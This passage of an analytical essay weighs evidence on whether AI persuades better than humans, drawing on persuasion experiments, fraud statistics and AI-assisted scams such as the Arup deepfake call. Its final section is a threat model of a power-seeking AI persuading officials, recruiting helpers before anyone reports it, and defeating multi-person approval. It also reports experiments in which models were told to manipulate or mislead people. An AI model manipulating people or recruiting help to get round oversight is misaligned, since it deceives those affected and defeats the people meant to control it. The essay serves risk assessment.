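The AI did best against the least skilled humans. It beat university employees with six hours of training, but it only tied with or lost to experts in phishing. That is good enough to replace many of the workers in a scam compound, who are also beginners working from a script. The AI did not multiply the odds of compliance by five or more in any of the four experiments. But the models were all much weaker than those available in late 2026, so these results may underestimate what AI can do now.

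All the requests were small. A person may install an app just to be nice to a new friend, without believing anything false about it. To send that friend $50,000, they have to believe in the investment, overcome their fear of losing the money, and perhaps lie to their bank. We don't know whether the trust the AI built in a week would survive a request for money, or whether the request would make people suspicious of everything that came before.

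The AI's advantage could also shrink or reverse when the stakes are high. Patience and constant attention help build trust, but the final stage of romance-baiting requires improvisation, and Gressel and colleagues expect humans to keep handling it even if AI takes over the rest. None of the experiments tested an AI against someone who repeatedly refused to hand over their savings.

A scam organisation that assigned some of its targets to AI and others to human operators would soon know which brought in more money. If police seized its records, as postal inspectors seized the mail-fraud databases, researchers could make the same comparison using real losses.

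## Experiments on whether more capable AI persuades better

The best large comparisons of AI and human persuaders so far come from politics and charity. The stakes are much lower than in fraud, but the experiments involve thousands of people instead of dozens. Several also compare different AI models, which directly tests the scaling claim's implication that more capable models should persuade far better than weaker ones.

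### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Hackenburg and colleagues, reports four experiments in which persuaders tried to change the opinions of 6,923 people over 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a typed conversation with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. They didn't know whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. A persuader's effect is how many more points opinion moved than in the control group.

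The researchers tried hard to find good human persuaders. Besides ordinary people recruited online, they used the top tenth of the 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament. They also hired 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. The last group was 19 professional canvassers, who had typically had about 10,000 conversations with the public and earned £140 an hour.

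| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI was more persuasive than every human group, though the size of its lead depends on the analysis. When the researchers pooled the first two experiments, the AI's effect was 13.9 points, 6.0 points more than the uncoached debaters'. Among people who began by opposing the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

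Skill also matters among the humans in the table, where the coached debaters had about twice the effect of ordinary people. But amateurs who had won a few rounds of a tournament did about as well as the professional canvassers. The debaters, who averaged nine years of competition, did only about one point better than the amateurs, which could be due to chance. Persuaders within the same group differed little, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points in underlying ability. Skill therefore varied much less than the con men's stories about gifted operators would suggest, at least in short typed conversations about policy.

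No individual human's estimate exceeded the AI's; the highest was 9.9 points, for one of the coached debaters. Most people had only about 8 to 25 conversations, too few to measure one person's ability well, so the statistical method pulls each estimate towards the average for that person's group. This would also lower the estimate for an exceptional persuader. Without this adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, fewer than the 16 or so we would expect by chance if every human were exactly as good as the AI. Humans who can match the AI must therefore be rare, but a few could exist.

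#### Raising money

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised money for that charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, over three times as much. The latest version of the paper puts the AI's lead at 14.7 pence, but early accounts give a smaller difference. Clark, in the newsletter *Import AI 462*, puts the lead at 10.8 pence and describes the AI as nearly three times as effective.

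The ratio between the AI's effect and the canvassers' is much less certain than the AI's lead. The canvassers' true effect could be between 1.5 and 11.6 pence, so the AI could be about two to eleven times as effective. The canvassers had to type, whereas charity canvassers usually talk to people in person. The AI had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve, an approach that had worked in an earlier experiment.

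Still, this result is good evidence that AI can change what people do, as well as what they say they think. It involved real money, and the AI's relative advantage was larger than it was for opinions. But the most anyone could lose was a £1 bonus they had only just received, and they were giving it to a good cause.

### Throughput and cleverness

The AI wrote 294 words per reply and began almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. To test how much this difference mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed in some conversations, with replies of about 55 words that arrived after about 92 seconds. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

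The AI seems to persuade better than the best humans because it can write more. When limited to human typing speed, it had about twice the effect of ordinary people but only matched coached champions, even with its other advantages, such as knowing far more facts than any debater.

Hackenburg and colleagues think that the AI wins by making more claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed AI about 12. Across all the groups of humans and AI systems, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were. The number of accurate claims explained less (75%), and people were almost completely unable to tell when a persuader was making things up. If the claims account for the whole difference between the fast and the slow AI, each doubling in their number is worth

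4.2 ÷ log₂(37 ÷ 12) ≈ 2.6 points

But this can't be the full explanation. After coaching, the debaters made about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase that implies a total of about 4.6. The slowed AI made more than twice as many claims as the debaters but was only as persuasive. The debaters must have persuaded more with each claim, perhaps by choosing better claims or by responding more closely to what the other person had said.

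An advantage based on throughput has a natural limit, because someone has to read the text. In a typical conversation with six replies, the AI wrote

294 × 6 ≈ 1,760 words

Reading this takes about seven of the 14 minutes at 240 words a minute, a normal reading speed. A far more intelligent system could not get people to read much faster. If it filled all 14 minutes, it could deliver about twice as many claims and gain perhaps 2.6 points. To do much better, it would have to find better things to say or keep people talking for longer.

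Throughput may also help less in fraud. A romance scammer who sends 300 words within a second obviously isn't a person, which is why Gressel and colleagues slowed their texting agent down. An AI that has to pass for human loses much of its speed advantage in any single conversation, though it can still run thousands of conversations at once. Human scammers also have faster methods than the debaters did, since operators in a scam compound can paste whole replies from a script, while the experiment's software disabled copying and pasting.

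An AI that people know to be an AI does not have this problem and can write as much as its reader is willing to read. The experiment's results therefore probably apply more to an adviser that is openly an AI than to a scammer.

### Larger and newer models

A second way to test the scaling claim is to keep the task the same and change the model. In 2024, larger models seemed hardly any more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models*, had 24 models write 720 short political messages and showed them to 25,982 Americans. They measured size by the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Each tenfold increase in size added about 2.9 points of persuasion, but the largest models were no more persuasive than some with 7 to 13 billion parameters. No model's messages were significantly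 more persuasive than those written by people.

The larger models did better mainly because they wrote coherently, stayed on topic and argued for the right side. Once the researchers accounted for this, size no longer made a significant difference. The best models already had perfect scores on these basics, so the researchers expected little further improvement for single messages. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, also describes diminishing returns. It cites a 2-billion-parameter model that, after special training, wrote content that spread through a social network better than that of much larger models.

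#### What makes a model persuasive

A conversation gives a model more chances to use its abilities than a single message does. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested this with 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. They measured each model's size by its training compute, the amount of calculation used in its initial training. They also varied post-training, the later training that shapes how a model behaves in conversation.

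| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) |
| --- | --- |
| Ten times the compute, all models | 1.6 |
| Ten times the compute, identical post-training | 1.8 |
| Ten times the compute, models post-trained by their developers | 0.3 (could be zero) |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, with different post-training | 3.5 |
| Picking the most persuasive of 12 or more possible replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
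| Personalising the arguments | 0.4 |

Larger models were more persuasive, but the gains were small. The newer GPT-4o beat the older one by more than the predicted gain from using a hundred times the compute (3.2 points). It also beat GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were probably much larger. At 1.59 points for each tenfold increase, another 10 points would take

10^(10 ÷ 1.59) ≈ 2 million times the compute

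This is far outside the data, which span about a ten-thousandfold range. Even within that range, persuasion rises by a fixed amount each time compute is multiplied by ten, not in proportion to compute, so each equal gain takes ten times as much compute as the last.

A defender of the scaling claim could reply that compute is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers also use post-training to make models more capable. A model that improves through post-training may be more persuasive because it is more intelligent. The studies can't rule this out for the two versions of GPT-4o, because OpenAI didn't publish what it had changed.

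The researchers trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds, and used it to choose among a small open model's replies. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, as high as that of the older GPT-4o. The small model's general ability had not improved, which suggests that persuasion is partly a separate skill that developers can train without making a model much smarter. A model this small can run on a laptop, so criminals could do the same if they had enough data on which messages work.

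Personalisation made little difference. The researchers gave models people's initial opinions and reasons, and in some conditions also their age, gender and politics. No method of using this information added more than one point. This bears on a common argument for superhuman persuasion, that an AI could discover exactly what moves each person. But an AI that had read someone's email would know far more about them than their age and party, and arguments about national policy may leave less room for personal appeals than a scam does. The phishing trials found a larger benefit from personal details.

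#### The 2026 models

The newest comparison of models, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), tested seven models from four companies on 19,145 people and concluded that progress in AI is making it more persuasive. In the first experiment, conversations with AI raised support by 20 percentage points for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college fees, while a campaign video raised it by 14. In an earlier study with an older model, AI and campaign advertising were about equally effective.

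But the video lasted less than a minute, while the AI wrote over 600 words and answered people's objections. Most people would expect a long conversation to work better than a short advertisement, so this comparison doesn't show that the AI was more skilled than the people who made the video.

The differences between models don't fit the scaling claim well. Chen and colleagues mention that Grok 4 scored about twice as high on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of knowledge and reasoning, as a leading OpenAI model released three months earlier. Yet Grok 4 was only about as persuasive as GPT-4.1, an earlier model. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most persuasive. Instructions mattered at least as much as the choice of model. Telling GPT-4.1 to focus on information, the best strategy in the 2025 study, reduced its effect from 17 points to 13.

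Models have become more persuasive over time, but a model's general ability does not reliably predict how persuasive it is. Models from the same period also differ little. On immigration, the most persuasive of the four moved 22% of people and the least persuasive moved 19%.

### Manipulative tactics

These experiments mostly tested arguments, but the scaling claim is about manipulation. A persuader who is free to frighten people, pressure them or make them doubt their own judgement might do much better than one who gives reasons. Akbulut and colleagues tested this with Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

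The conversations were about public policy, investments or food supplements. In each one the model had a hidden goal, such as getting people to favour a riskier fund. The researchers told it to use manipulative tactics with some participants, and gave it the same goal with others but told it not to deceive them or invent facts. A third group read cards with one-sided information instead of talking to an AI. Afterwards participants could act on their opinion, for instance by investing a bonus of about a dollar.

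The instruction to manipulate raised the share of replies with a manipulative cue from 8.8% to 30.3%. The researchers counted these cues only in the policy conversations, which had at least five replies. If the cues were spread evenly, about 84% of people talking to the AI instructed to manipulate met at least one in five replies, compared with about 37% of those talking to the AI without that instruction. A large effect of manipulation should have shown up in the results, but on policy the two versions of the AI did equally well on every measure. Both usually did better than the cards.

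The other two subjects had exceptions. In finance, manipulation made people more likely to become surer of an opinion they already leaned towards, but not more likely to invest their bonus. In health, it made people more likely to switch from one supplement to the other.

Appeals to fear or guilt may have backfired. People were less likely to adopt the AI's view when it used these appeals, and more likely to when it attacked an outside group or encouraged distrust of their surroundings. These are only correlations. The model may have appealed to fear when it was already failing to persuade someone, which would make fear look ineffective even if it helped a little.

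In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues also found that a model was no more persuasive when told to make up information than when told to use facts. But this was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The study's more persuasive models did tend to be less accurate, apparently because they made so many claims that more of them were wrong.

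Neither experiment closely resembles the way scammers deceive people. A fake investment platform works by supplying false evidence, not by pressure. Gemini could only talk, and the people it talked to had no reason to fear it or feel attached to it. The results are good evidence that crude pressure adds little to a short conversation, but much weaker evidence about carefully staged deception.

### Misleading people who are paid to be right

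A better test of deception gives people a reason to resist it. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), 1,242 people took part in a quiz as quiz-takers or persuaders. Each quiz-taker answered ten questions with two options each and earned money for correct answers. Most quiz-takers chatted with a persuader, either a paid human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. These quiz-takers knew the persuader might not be helpful.

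People chose the wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Claude argued for it and 35.4% of the time when a human did. People who took the quiz alone were wrong about 30% of the time, so most of these mistakes would have happened without persuasion. Deception lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points with Claude and 8 with humans. By this measure Claude was about twice as effective at misleading people, though most people still gave the right answer.

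The result depends partly on the model. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, people went along with the AI 62.6% of the time overall and with human persuaders 59.3% of the time on the same types of question, a difference that could be due to chance. DeepSeek was still better than humans at deception (34.7% against 28.2%), but this comparison is weaker because the human data came from the earlier experiment.

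Writing more may explain some of Claude's lead here too, since it wrote about 70 words per question and the humans wrote 14. Liu and colleagues think confidence also played a part, because Claude used more words like "completely" and "totally", and people were more likely to follow persuaders who used them. But in the expert study, the AI used fewer such words than the humans and was still more persuasive, so confident language can't be the general explanation.

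Claude's lead over the human persuaders shrank by about one percentage point per question, from about 13 points on the first question to about four on the tenth. The human persuaders did not become less effective. Much of Claude's decline seems to have come from people noticing when it was wrong. After someone stayed confident of the right answer despite Claude's argument for the wrong one, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. When a human persuader failed in the same way, it made almost no difference to how often people followed their later advice.

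This is encouraging because it suggests that people quickly stop trusting an AI that misleads them. But they have to notice that it is misleading them. Quiz-takers knew many of the answers, whereas a victim of romance-baiting may see nothing wrong until the money is gone.

The quiz also comes closer than the political experiments to testing Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because wrong answers cost people money. But their prediction compares AI with trained humans, and the human persuaders in the quiz were paid but untrained. The expert humans in the other experiments asked people to change an opinion or give to charity. None of these experiments had expert humans ask for something that would harm the person they were persuading.

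### From opinions to savings

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found no sign that a persuader who is better at changing opinions is also better at getting people to act. In two experiments with 14,779 people, AI models tried to get participants to sign real petitions, which required their name and email address. A conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

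The researchers then compared models and strategies. The ones that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second. These estimates are imprecise because they rest on only 15 and 8 combinations of model and strategy, so the true correlations could be moderate, as high as about 0.55 in the first experiment.

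The results on giving people information make the difference more believable. Telling the AI to give people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the worst of eight ways to get them to sign. People who felt they had learned more changed their opinions more, but were no more likely to sign. If the AI's main advantage is the amount of information it can deliver, that advantage may not help much in getting people to act. The donation experiment is evidence against this, because the AI gave people facts about what their money would do and easily beat the canvassers. Facts that show why an act is worthwhile may work differently from facts about the issue in general.

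The AI also changed opinions mostly among people who had disagreed, but it got signatures mostly from people who already supported the cause, so they were doing something they were already willing to do. Many scammers similarly find people who already want a flat, a prize or a partner. But nobody starts out willing to send their savings to a criminal, so at some point the scammer has to overcome resistance.

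People have little reason to resist moving from 45 to 58 on a scale of agreement, but before sending someone their savings they would probably look for objections, sleep on it and talk to someone. That delay matters because the effects of a single conversation fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people from the first three expert experiments again in September 2026, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. People who had talked to the AI about Save the Children gave no more of a new £1 bonus than the others did.

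A scammer doesn't need the effect to last ten months, because they can write again the next morning. None of these experiments tried to persuade the same person of the same thing every day for weeks. An AI's persistence should help it most over such repeated contact, but repeated contact also gives people more chances to notice that something is wrong.

The experiments therefore solidly support the weakest version of the claim about superhuman persuasion. AI already persuades better than experts in short typed conversations, though the margin is modest, and the models in these studies are weaker than the best ones now available. Among people who had opposed a policy, the odds of ending up in favour were 1.8 to 2.9 times as high with the AI as with humans, depending on which group of humans it was compared with.

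In the earlier model of a scam, 5% of the people who engage go on to pay. If AI improved the odds of payment by the same factor as above, the share who pay would rise to between 9% and 13%, roughly doubling the number of victims. That would be terrible for the victims, but it is far from near-certain control. This estimate also assumes that an advantage measured with opinions would carry over to decisions about savings, which the petition experiments give good reason to doubt.

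## AI in actual fraud: what the records show

If AI had already doubled the share of people who pay scammers, official fraud figures should show some sign of it. Reported losses have risen steeply since chatbots became widely available, but scammers could have caused that just by reaching more people. Better measures of persuasion are the share of people reporting a scam who lost money and the median loss, which a few enormous thefts can't distort as they would an average.

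### Losses in the United States

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of online crime. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives 1,008,597 complaints for 2025 and losses of $20.9 billion, 26% more than in 2024. The table shows how five types of fraud changed between the two years. The percentages are calculated from the published totals.

| Type of fraud | Complaints | Total losses | Average loss per complaint |
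| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investment | +52% | +32% | −14% |
| Government impersonation | +87% | +97% | +5% |
| Romance and confidence | +29% | +38% | +7% |
| Employment | +23% | +37% | +12% |
| Business email compromise | +16% | +10% | −5% |

The average loss per complaint is the share of complainants who lost money multiplied by the average amount they lost. Stronger persuasion should raise this average, but it fell for investment fraud and business email compromise, the two costliest types, and rose by at most 12% for the other three. Most of the growth in total losses came from the number of complaints, as we would expect if scammers were reaching more people and succeeding about as often as before. This evidence is indirect, though, because more people could have paid while each paid less.

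The best evidence for stronger persuasion in the official figures is the share of people reporting fraud to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) who lost money. That share rose from 27% in 2023 to 38% in 2024, while the number of reports stayed about the same, so about 41% more people reported losing money. Total losses rose by only 25%, so the average loss among people who lost money fell by about 11%. The median loss was about $500 in both years.

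A change in the mix of scams could explain part of the rise. In *Exposed to Scams*, 53% of people who reported a scam on social media had lost money, compared with 11% for telephone scams. But at those rates, about a quarter of all reports would have had to move from telephone to social media within a year to explain the whole rise, which seems too many. People who lost nothing may also have become less likely to report. We don't know how much of the rise these two changes explain together.

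The newest figures are even harder to compare. The FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) gives 3 million reports and $15.9 billion in losses for 2025, up from 2.6 million reports the year before. But the agency also added 70 data sources to its database that year, according to its *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2026). A single campaign can also change the totals. Reports of government impostors rose by 40%, which the FTC (2026) attributes partly to mass text messages about unpaid road tolls. About a million people reported impostor scams of all kinds. Roughly four in five of them lost nothing, and the median loss among the rest was $700, according to Quartz (2026).

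Under-reporting affects all these numbers. The FTC cites a finding that only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau. If that share rose to 6%, the number of victims in the records would rise by 25% without any increase in fraud. People who lost a lot are probably more likely to report, which would inflate both the share who lost money and the median loss. Other victims don't report because they don't know they are being scammed. This was true of 78% of the 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud whom the FBI contacted in 2025.

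### Losses in the UK and Ireland

British banks have comparable figures going back to before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) includes payments that customers made themselves because a scammer had tricked them. Losses from these payments fell slightly, from £583 million in 2021 to £576 million in 2025, even without adjusting for inflation. The number of cases rose by 27%, so the average loss fell from about £2,980 to £2,320. In romance scams, the number of cases nearly doubled, and the average loss fell by about a third.

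Losses rose by 19% between 2024 and 2025, and investment, romance and purchase scams all reached record totals. But victims of investment and romance fraud can take years to realise what has happened, so some of these scams began much earlier. Since October 2024, most victims have also had a right to reimbursement, which gives them a stronger reason to report.

UK Finance counts only cases in which someone lost money, so its figures don't show how many attempts failed. But BioCatch, a company that sells fraud-detection software, writes in the same report that scam attempts at nine British financial institutions rose by 62% in 2025, while successful cases across the industry rose by 7%. If both figures covered the same banks, the success rate per attempt would have fallen by about a third, as the model predicts when targeting takes less effort. But the figures cover different groups of banks,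 and better software would also detect more attempts, so this is only weak evidence of a fall.

In Ireland, by contrast, the average fraudulent payment seems to have grown. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026) reports that the number of fraudulent payments rose only marginally, so the average must have risen by roughly a quarter. But these figures also include payments that the account holder never authorised, and in a small country a few very large thefts could account for much of the change.

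### Complaints that mention AI

In 2025 the FBI labelled 22,364 complaints as related to AI (2.2% of all complaints), with losses of $893 million (4.3% of all losses). The label means only that the complaint mentions AI, and the FBI did not establish that the scammer used it.

The count could therefore be wrong in both directions. It would include someone who lost money on a fake "AI trading robot" even if a person wrote every message, and miss someone who spent months talking to a chatbot without realising it. The FBI thinks many victims of investment scams don't realise how far AI may be involved. According to its tables for older victims, it didn't record the label in 2023 or 2024, so the count can't show a trend yet.

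AI-related complaints involved an average loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. But 71% of the money was lost to investment fraud, which causes large losses with or without AI, so the difference doesn't show that AI doubles what people lose. Comparing complaints of the same type gives a mixed result.

| Type of fraud | Complaints mentioning AI | Their average loss | Average loss for all complaints of this type |
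| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investment | 4,356 | $145,000 | $118,500 |
| Employment | 691 | $18,200 | $14,700 |
| Romance and confidence | 626 | $30,400 | $40,100 |
| Tech support | 574 | $33,900 | $44,700 |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $27,200 | $24,600 |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $224,000 | $123,000 |

In romance and tech support scams, where the scammer has to do a lot of talking, complaints that mentioned AI involved smaller losses than average. Losses in complaints that mentioned AI were furthest above average for business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a boss or supplier to redirect a company's payment. But there were only 135 of these complaints, so one or two very large thefts could have produced the difference.

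Voice cloning accounts for little of the recorded losses, despite the attention it gets. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to "distress" scams, in which a caller pretends to be a relative in trouble. That is about 0.02% of all losses reported to the FBI.

### What AI companies see

AI companies can see what scammers ask their models to do. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes a group, probably in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to write and translate job offers in six languages, including Swahili and Haitian Creole. The offers promised high pay for trivial tasks such as liking social media posts. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a Telegram bot, with more than 10,000 users a month, that helped romance scammers write emotionally intelligent replies.

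The FBI lists similar uses, including fake profiles, cloned voices and videos of celebrities recommending investments. It also says that investment scammers use AI to quickly generate thousands of conversations, each of which looks different to its recipient. A human who had enough time and spoke the right language could do most of these tasks. The main exception is cloning a particular person's voice or face.

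These accounts show that scammers use AI, but not how much it helps them. A company can read the message its model wrote, but usually can't see whether the recipient sent any money. It also can't see scammers who run open models on their own computers.

### The Arup video call

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, got a message that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer. It mentioned a secret transaction, and the employee suspected phishing. The employee then joined a video call in which the finance chief and several colleagues were all deepfakes, AI-generated imitations of real people. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, about $25.6 million, and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office.

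According to Hong Kong police, the scammers had prepared the fake video in advance from public recordings. The figures on the screen gave instructions but hardly interacted with the employee. The written message had failed to convince the employee, but the call succeeded. AI made a large difference by supplying false evidence, much as the accomplices did in the big store, rather than by arguing well. Few people in early 2024 knew that a scammer could fake a whole meeting.

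The fraud relied on better impersonation rather than stronger persuasion. A call to the finance chief on a known number would have exposed it, however realistic the video was. Nobody knows how many similar attempts failed because an employee did check.

Criminals can also steal millions from organisations without a deepfake. In April 2025, a city government in Oregon wired more than $6 million to a fraudulent account, and the FBI doesn't mention AI in its description of the case. The bank recalled the payment because the FBI had already flagged the receiving account in another case. Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for only 1% of American losses to business email compromise that year.

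In Britain, losses to criminals posing as police or bank staff fell to £55.5 million, the lowest since 2020, and losses to fake chief executives fell to their lowest since 2021, according to UK Finance. We would expect these losses to have risen if deepfakes had made impersonation much more profitable overall. However, banks now check whether the name on an account matches the intended recipient, which helps against this kind of fraud in particular, so impersonation may have improved while defences improved faster.

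### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. By Binance's account, the attack began with a fake job interview and involved a compromised employee computer (Betz, 2026, *Binance details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B crypto heist*). The hackers also used a tampered developer tool and one of Binance's internal AI tools (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). They had spent months getting into the company's systems. By early November, Binance had replaced 98% of the missing assets, according to Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews* (2026).

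In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026), security executive Ori Segal argues that the only new element was the hijacked AI tool, which belonged to the victim rather than the attacker. He says the other steps needed no AI.

The history of such thefts supports what he says about the interviews. In 2022, before ChatGPT was released, hackers stole more than $500 million from the network behind the game Axie Infinity. The crypto news site The Block reported that they got in through a fake job offer to an engineer. A job offer is a good lure because it gives a stranger a reason to ask for someone's time and send them files.

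The size of the theft is also a very poor measure of how persuasive the hackers were. They only had to make an interview seem genuine. They then took the $6.3 billion through their access to Binance's systems, without persuading anyone to hand it over. That amount equals 30% of all the losses reported to the FBI in 2025, so including one such theft in an annual total could make it look as if people had suddenly become much easier to deceive.

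### Telling the explanations apart

Better impersonation, lower cost and stronger persuasion can all increase losses, and one scam can involve all three, but their other effects should differ.

| Explanation | What we should see | Data that would test it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better impersonation | More people pay someone posing as a boss, relative or bank, unless they check by another route | Losses from such scams at similar firms with and without a rule to call back |
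| Lower cost | More attempts, with a smaller share succeeding | Counts of scam calls, messages and adverts, matched to payments |
| Stronger persuasion | A larger share of those who reply go on to pay, in the same type of scam | Yearly random surveys that ask about contact, replies and payments separately |

Lower cost and wider reach are currently the best explanation for most of the figures. Nearly 30% of Americans who lost money to a scam in 2025 said it began on social media, where, the FTC notes, scammers can reach people very cheaply. British banks that handle payments through other companies' apps told Open Banking (2026) that fraud was growing broadly in line with the number of payments, and that it was more sophisticated but not fundamentally different. None of these sources measures persuasion well enough to rule out a modest contribution from it.

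Banks could measure scammers' persuasiveness more directly than anyone else, because they know which customers saw a warning and which of them paid anyway. If a bank showed the same warning for several years, and a growing share of customers facing one type of scam ignored it, scammers would probably be getting more persuasive. The bank would have to allow for customers getting used to the warning, perhaps by showing it for the first time to a new random group each year.

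The FBI could do something similar with the people it contacts about cryptocurrency fraud. It estimates that its warnings saved them $226 million in 2025, or about $60,000 each, but this depends on a guess about how much they would otherwise have sent. The number who kept paying after an agent told them about the fraud would be more useful, because it would show how much influence scammers have over people who already trust them.

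## Does the scam evidence apply to catastrophic AI scenarios?

A victim who keeps paying after an FBI agent has explained the fraud is under strong influence, but he can usually ruin only himself. An AI system seeking power would need people to do more than hand over their savings, such as approve a dangerous order. How well fraud predicts whether such a system would succeed depends on whether it has to persuade one particular person, anyone who will help, a whole population, or users who already trust it.

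### One chosen person

Suppose an AI has to persuade one particular official because nobody else can authorise an action. The closest kind of fraud is targeted fraud, in which a scammer studies a particular executive or finance clerk and poses as someone they know. Such frauds sometimes succeed, as at Arup, but nobody counts the failed attempts, and the successes are far from showing that every chosen target would give in.

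Fraud research also does little to help the persuader predict whether this official will comply. Circumstances seem to matter more than personal traits, which favours a persuader who can wait. Most of the hospital employees eventually clicked on a phishing email, and an AI could likewise try many stories on the same person. But an official who refuses to break the rules will probably be more suspicious of the next request and may tell a colleague, whereas an employee who ignores a phishing email may not even have noticed it.

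Fraud figures may also overstate what an AI could do in a catastrophic scenario, because scammers choose their victims. Romance-baiting teams drop weak prospects, but an AI that needs one particular official can't move on to someone else. In a worked example of Herley's model, 3.3% of the people the scammer pursued paid, though only 0.01% of the whole population would have. Using the first figure as the chance of persuading a randomly chosen person would overestimate that chance by a factor of 330.

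This objection is weaker if several people could do what the AI wants, because the AI can then look for the easiest target, as scammers do. If any one of 50 officials could do it, and each independently has a 1% chance of complying, the chance that at least one complies is 39%.

### Any willing helper

For some purposes the AI may need only somebody to sign for a delivery or open a bank account. The closest frauds are mass-market scams and the recruitment of money mules. Here the fraud evidence supports the threat strongly. If 1% of people comply and the AI approaches 200 of them independently, the chance of at least one helper is

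1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

An AI wouldn't need superhuman persuasion to get a person's help. If it had money, it could pay them, and they wouldn't have to know who or what they were working for.

The 1% is an assumption, though, and the rate for a seriously harmful request could be far lower. If only 1 person in 10,000 would comply, an AI that approached 200 people would have a 2% chance of finding a helper, and it would need to approach about 20,000 to reach 87%.

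Each approach also carries a risk. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the person reports it. We can ignore everyone who neither helps nor reports, so the chance that a helper comes before the first report is

0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.05) ≈ 17%

Approaching more people can't improve the chance of finding a helper before being reported, because each approach could also lead to a report. On average, the first helper or report comes after about 17 approaches. If only 1 person in 10,000 would comply, the chance of finding a helper first falls to 0.2%.

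Scammers can mostly ignore reports, because few victims make them and the police rarely catch anyone. An AI might be able to ignore them too, since a report of a strange message could look like a prank. If only one report in five, rather than every report, led someone to stop the AI, its chance of finding a helper before it is stopped would rise from 17% to 50%. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether someone investigates the first reports.

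The 200 approaches may not be independent either. If the AI tells everyone the same story, a bad story fails with all of them. Suppose there is a 50% chance that 2% of people would fall for the story and a 50% chance that nobody would. The average is still 1%, but the chance of at least one helper falls from 87% to 49%. The AI could avoid this by varying its stories, as phishers do. A public warning would be harder to avoid, because it could make everyone more cautious at once.

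### Several approvers

Many organisations require more than one person to approve a dangerous or expensive action. If three people must agree, and each independently has a 1% chance of complying, the chance that all three do is

0.01³ = 1 in 1,000,000

The table shows how these chances change as the persuader becomes more skilled. As before, a person starts with a 1% chance of complying, and greater skill multiplies the odds.

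| Odds of compliance multiplied by | One chosen person | At least one of 200 people | A helper before the first report | All three approvers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 87% | 17% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 3 | 2.9% | 99.7% | 37% | 1 in 39,000 |
| 10 | 9.2% | nearly 100% | 65% | 1 in 1,300 |
| 100 | 50% | nearly 100% | 91% | 1 in 8 |

Tripling the odds is roughly the largest advantage AI had over humans in the policy conversations. It barely changes the chance of finding one helper among 200, because a mediocre persuader would probably find one anyway. It makes the most difference with the three approvers, who become about 25 times as likely to all comply. Multiplying the odds by ten would make that about 770 times as likely.

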